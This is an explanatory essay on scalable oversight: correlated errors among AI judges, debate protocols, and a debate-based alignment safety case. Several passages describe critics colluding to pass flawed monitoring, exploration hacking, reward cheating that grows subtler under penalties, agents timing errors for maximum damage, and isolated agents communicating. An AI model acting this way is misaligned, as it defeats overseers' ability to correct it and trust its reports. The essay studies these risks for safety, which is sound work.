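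Training can make shared errors a bigger problem than these averages indicate. The averages apply to a fixed set of answers, but a generator rewarded by the panel shifts towards whatever the panel accepts. An answer earns full reward if it fools all three judges but loses the vote if it fools only one. By the end of training, answers that fool all three could make up far more than 5% of what the generator writes.

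Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models share mistakes. It isn't enough to count how often two models agree, because accurate models often agree just by being right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

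similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Error consistency treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they choose different wrong answers. It also ignores how confident the models are. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% is almost the same as one that gives them 51% and 49%, but their top choices differ.

Goel and colleagues kept the formula but calculated the observed and expected agreement from the models' probabilities, and they called the result Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). On a multiple-choice question, the observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement comes from two imaginary independent models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real ones and spread the rest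 evenly over the wrong options.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.7. Independent models would agree on the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03, for a total of 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

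### Judges that favour similar models

To see whether similarity affects verdicts, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. They measured similarity separately, on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84.

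Part of this is legitimate, since accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble an accurate judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. In one case, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

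Goel and colleagues compare a judge's preference for models similar to itself to the way human interviewers favour candidates who resemble them. The explanation may be simpler, since a judge that works from its own knowledge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Suppose a generator gets 20 of 100 problems wrong and a judge gives 10 wrong verdicts. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the judge accepts about two of the 20 wrong solutions. If all the judge's errors fall on problems the generator also gets wrong, it accepts ten. The judge is 90% accurate in both cases, so its accuracy does not show how well it would supervise this generator.

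Similarity also mattered in weak-to-strong training. Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more on tasks where they were less like their teachers. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, however, students recovered more of the performance gap when the teacher was close to them in size. Both findings can hold, because models of similar size can know different things, and a student far ahead of its teacher can gain many points while recovering only a small share of a large gap.

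The most worrying result for stronger systems is that models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable. CAPA adjusts for accuracy, so this is not just because capable models are right more often. The judging experiment gives some reason for optimism, since larger judges were generally less biased towards models similar to themselves. But both findings come from models available by early 2025, and neither shows how alike the errors of much stronger systems will be.

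In self-play debate, the generator and critic are as similar as possible because they have the same weights. If the model has learned something false, the critic has no basis for objecting when the generator relies on it. Debate can still work if the model is better at finding an error in a finished solution than at avoiding it, as the generators in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were. It is an open question whether that difference persists in much stronger models on problems that people cannot solve.

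### Agents that cooperate against the supervisor

Agents can also deliberately fail to check one another, which researchers call collusion. A critic might ignore a flaw it had found, or an auditor might mark a suspicious transcript as harmless. Collusion would not necessarily require secret messages, because copies of one model might have the same aims and predict one another's actions. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks in the summer of 2026, although apparently nobody had rewarded those agents for opposing one another.

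Constant-sum rewards remove one motive for collusion. In the debates run by Kenton and colleagues, if a critic's silence about an error raised the generator's reward from 0.25 to 0.75, the critic's own reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.25. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, no agreement can raise both, and taking turns to win would give each player an average of only 0.5. If the rules let both players win whenever they agreed, a critic could earn full reward by approving everything.

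But these rewards cover only what happens inside the game. Suppose both copies would benefit if flawed monitoring software passed review, because the flaw would later let them act unobserved. The critic then has a reason to keep quiet, even though doing so loses it the debate. Training should push against this, since a critic that speaks up earns more than one that stays silent. However, training can reinforce objections only if the critic sometimes makes them, because otherwise all its attempts earn the same low reward.

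Once training ends, the reward no longer affects the model. A critic that opposed the generator only to earn reward might then stop opposing it, unless the developer keeps training the critic while it is in use.

### Judging a much stronger arguer

A critic that tries hard to win still needs a judge who can recognise a good objection. In the debate games of Engels and colleagues, a fixed judge did not become much less accurate as the debaters got stronger, probably because both sides argued better. This may not hold when the debaters are much more capable than the judge.

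Suppose the judge can check the deciding point in some debates and is always right about those. In the rest, the side with the wrong answer wins 60% of the time through better rhetoric. If the judge can check 80% of debates, it is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88% of the time. If it can check only 20%, it is right 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. At 10%, it is right 46% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

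According to debate theory, the checkable share should stay high, because a capable critic can break a dispute down until only a small point remains. But a dishonest debater will look for arguments that resist being broken down this way, and obfuscated arguments are the clearest known example. In an online comment, Irving writes that experiments since the original work on these arguments have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem. If so, it is not reassuring that they have rarely found it. He hopes for more debate experiments with human participants and datasets designed to test whether the problem occurs.

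### A safety case based on debate

In a safety case, a developer explains why a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step of the reasoning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before debate training could justify trusting a deployed system. Earlier safety case sketches were arguments that a system was unable to do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it. Buhl and colleagues consider a system that could do serious harm and ask how a developer might show that it won't.

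Buhl and colleagues use the example of a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company that might sabotage the company's research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy of the agent answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements and expect people to have fewer systematic biases about the rest.

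The developer would have to defend four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which both play their best strategies most of the time.
2. Close to such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. An error rate below that limit cannot lead to unacceptable outcomes.

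The forum summary *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* frames the safety case in terms of outer alignment (training for the right objective) and inner alignment (the system really pursuing that objective). Debate would provide outer alignment if there were also exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Continued training would then provide enough inner alignment for settings where a single mistake does little damage.

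### Whether training has reached an equilibrium

A debater's reward may stop rising because it has found its best strategy, because it is stuck, or because it is avoiding certain strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues call this last possibility exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward.

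Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get such a guarantee, and they expect it to require new ways of examining a model's internal workings. They suggest freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence it was not holding back. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best to estimate a lower bound on what the debater should be able to achieve with more training.

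The test with a frozen debater could fail if both players are copies of one model, because the opponent might also hold back. The frozen debater's reward would then stay the same, and the model would pass. Kenton and colleagues froze a generator and trained only the critic, but they rewarded the critic using the known answers to study how well it could learn. Their experiment does not show whether the generator had been avoiding anything.

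A developer who could prove that training had reached an equilibrium would still need to know that honesty wins at that equilibrium. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes models that increasingly cheat to get high scores. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If clever cheating also wins debates, more thorough training will produce more of it.

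### Whether the equilibrium is honest

The main support for the second claim is the theory of prover-estimator debate. It was unpublished when Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch, and others have since corrected its main theorem. Even the corrected theorem applies to real people or models only if they meet its conditions.

One condition is that the judgements at the end of a debate, whether made by people or by a model that simulates them, reward correct answers reliably enough. The study of detective stories by Liu and colleagues suggests that rhetoric can move human verdicts by several percentage points, although the effect might be smaller in the sketch because it covers only questions about AI research. But if people share a mistaken belief about how neural networks learn, debate will reward answers that agree with it, and a model that simulates people accurately will reproduce the mistake.

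### Mistakes after deployment

A system that was honest in training may behave differently on new kinds of questions. The company would therefore keep holding debates on the questions that come up in use, and keep training on the results. This requires a low-stakes setting, where the company can tolerate the mistakes the system makes before training corrects them.

Let ρ be the most damage that a single decision can do and k the delay before retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything that could be lost. Buhl and colleagues cite a result for a perfect training objective, in which the total loss over T steps, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than in proportion to

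ρ × k × √T

This limit only doubles when the number of steps quadruples, so the average loss per step falls. But a real judge is an imperfect objective. If it rewards the wrong answer to one question in a hundred, continued training will not correct those answers, and the loss from them will grow in proportion to the number of questions. Experiments also offer little evidence about how honesty changes in use. Kenton and colleagues trained and tested their model on the same kind of mathematics problem, so their results provide little information about new kinds of questions.

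The fourth claim depends on security as well as honesty. Resetting the data centre limits how far the agent can coordinate its actions over time, but only if nothing gets out. The OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate in July 2026 were also supposed to be isolated. That incident suggests that developers should test such isolation before they rely on it, but it does not refute the plan, because the agents' environment differed from the offline data centre in the sketch.

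The error rate is also an average, so it doesn't reflect how much harm each error does. If the agent gets 1% of 1,000 questions wrong, the company could tolerate the errors if they led to ten wasted experiments, but ten false reports that the next model is safe could do much more damage. An agent with aims of its own would have reason to save its errors for the questions where they would do such damage.

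### Combining arguments

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong safety argument from their sketch, though they hope better techniques will change this. They suggest combining it with other evidence, such as studies of a model's internal workings or tests that tempt the system to misbehave.

A combination of arguments, like a panel of judges, is stronger if its parts have different weaknesses. Extra arguments would add little if they all assumed that the model does not hide its abilities during testing.

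*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases have departed from practice in the safety-critical industries where the term originated. Those industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to present them after development to justify deployment. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who choose the deployment setting before training and continue training after deployment. But they focus on a single danger, so a company would need further arguments about misuse and accidents.

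### Yudkowsky and Irving on the difficulty of the problem

At the ILIAD III Conference in August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, coauthor of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they first took turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject. Each showed how strongly he disagreed by raising or lowering a hand.

Yudkowsky began with superalignment, the problem of aligning systems much more capable than people, which he expected to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving strongly disagreed. They later discussed how Resolution, a new organisation where Irving is chief scientist, hopes to make a difference, and then scalable oversight in depth.

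Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions, so a better debate protocol would not be enough to refute it. A company could have a sound protocol and still skip the exploration tests, isolate its agents badly, or release a system before the evidence is ready. The safety case sketch suggests how much an institution would have to get right.

Despite his disagreement, Irving said in a separate interview with 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down was now, and that a careful analysis would probably put it some way in the past. He thought one developer would find it hard to slow down alone, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown.

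Researchers at the leading companies also describe the problem as unsolved. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as saying that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes that no laboratory has sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring. Christiano, who helped develop debate and iterated amplification, now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup plan in case present methods fail completely.
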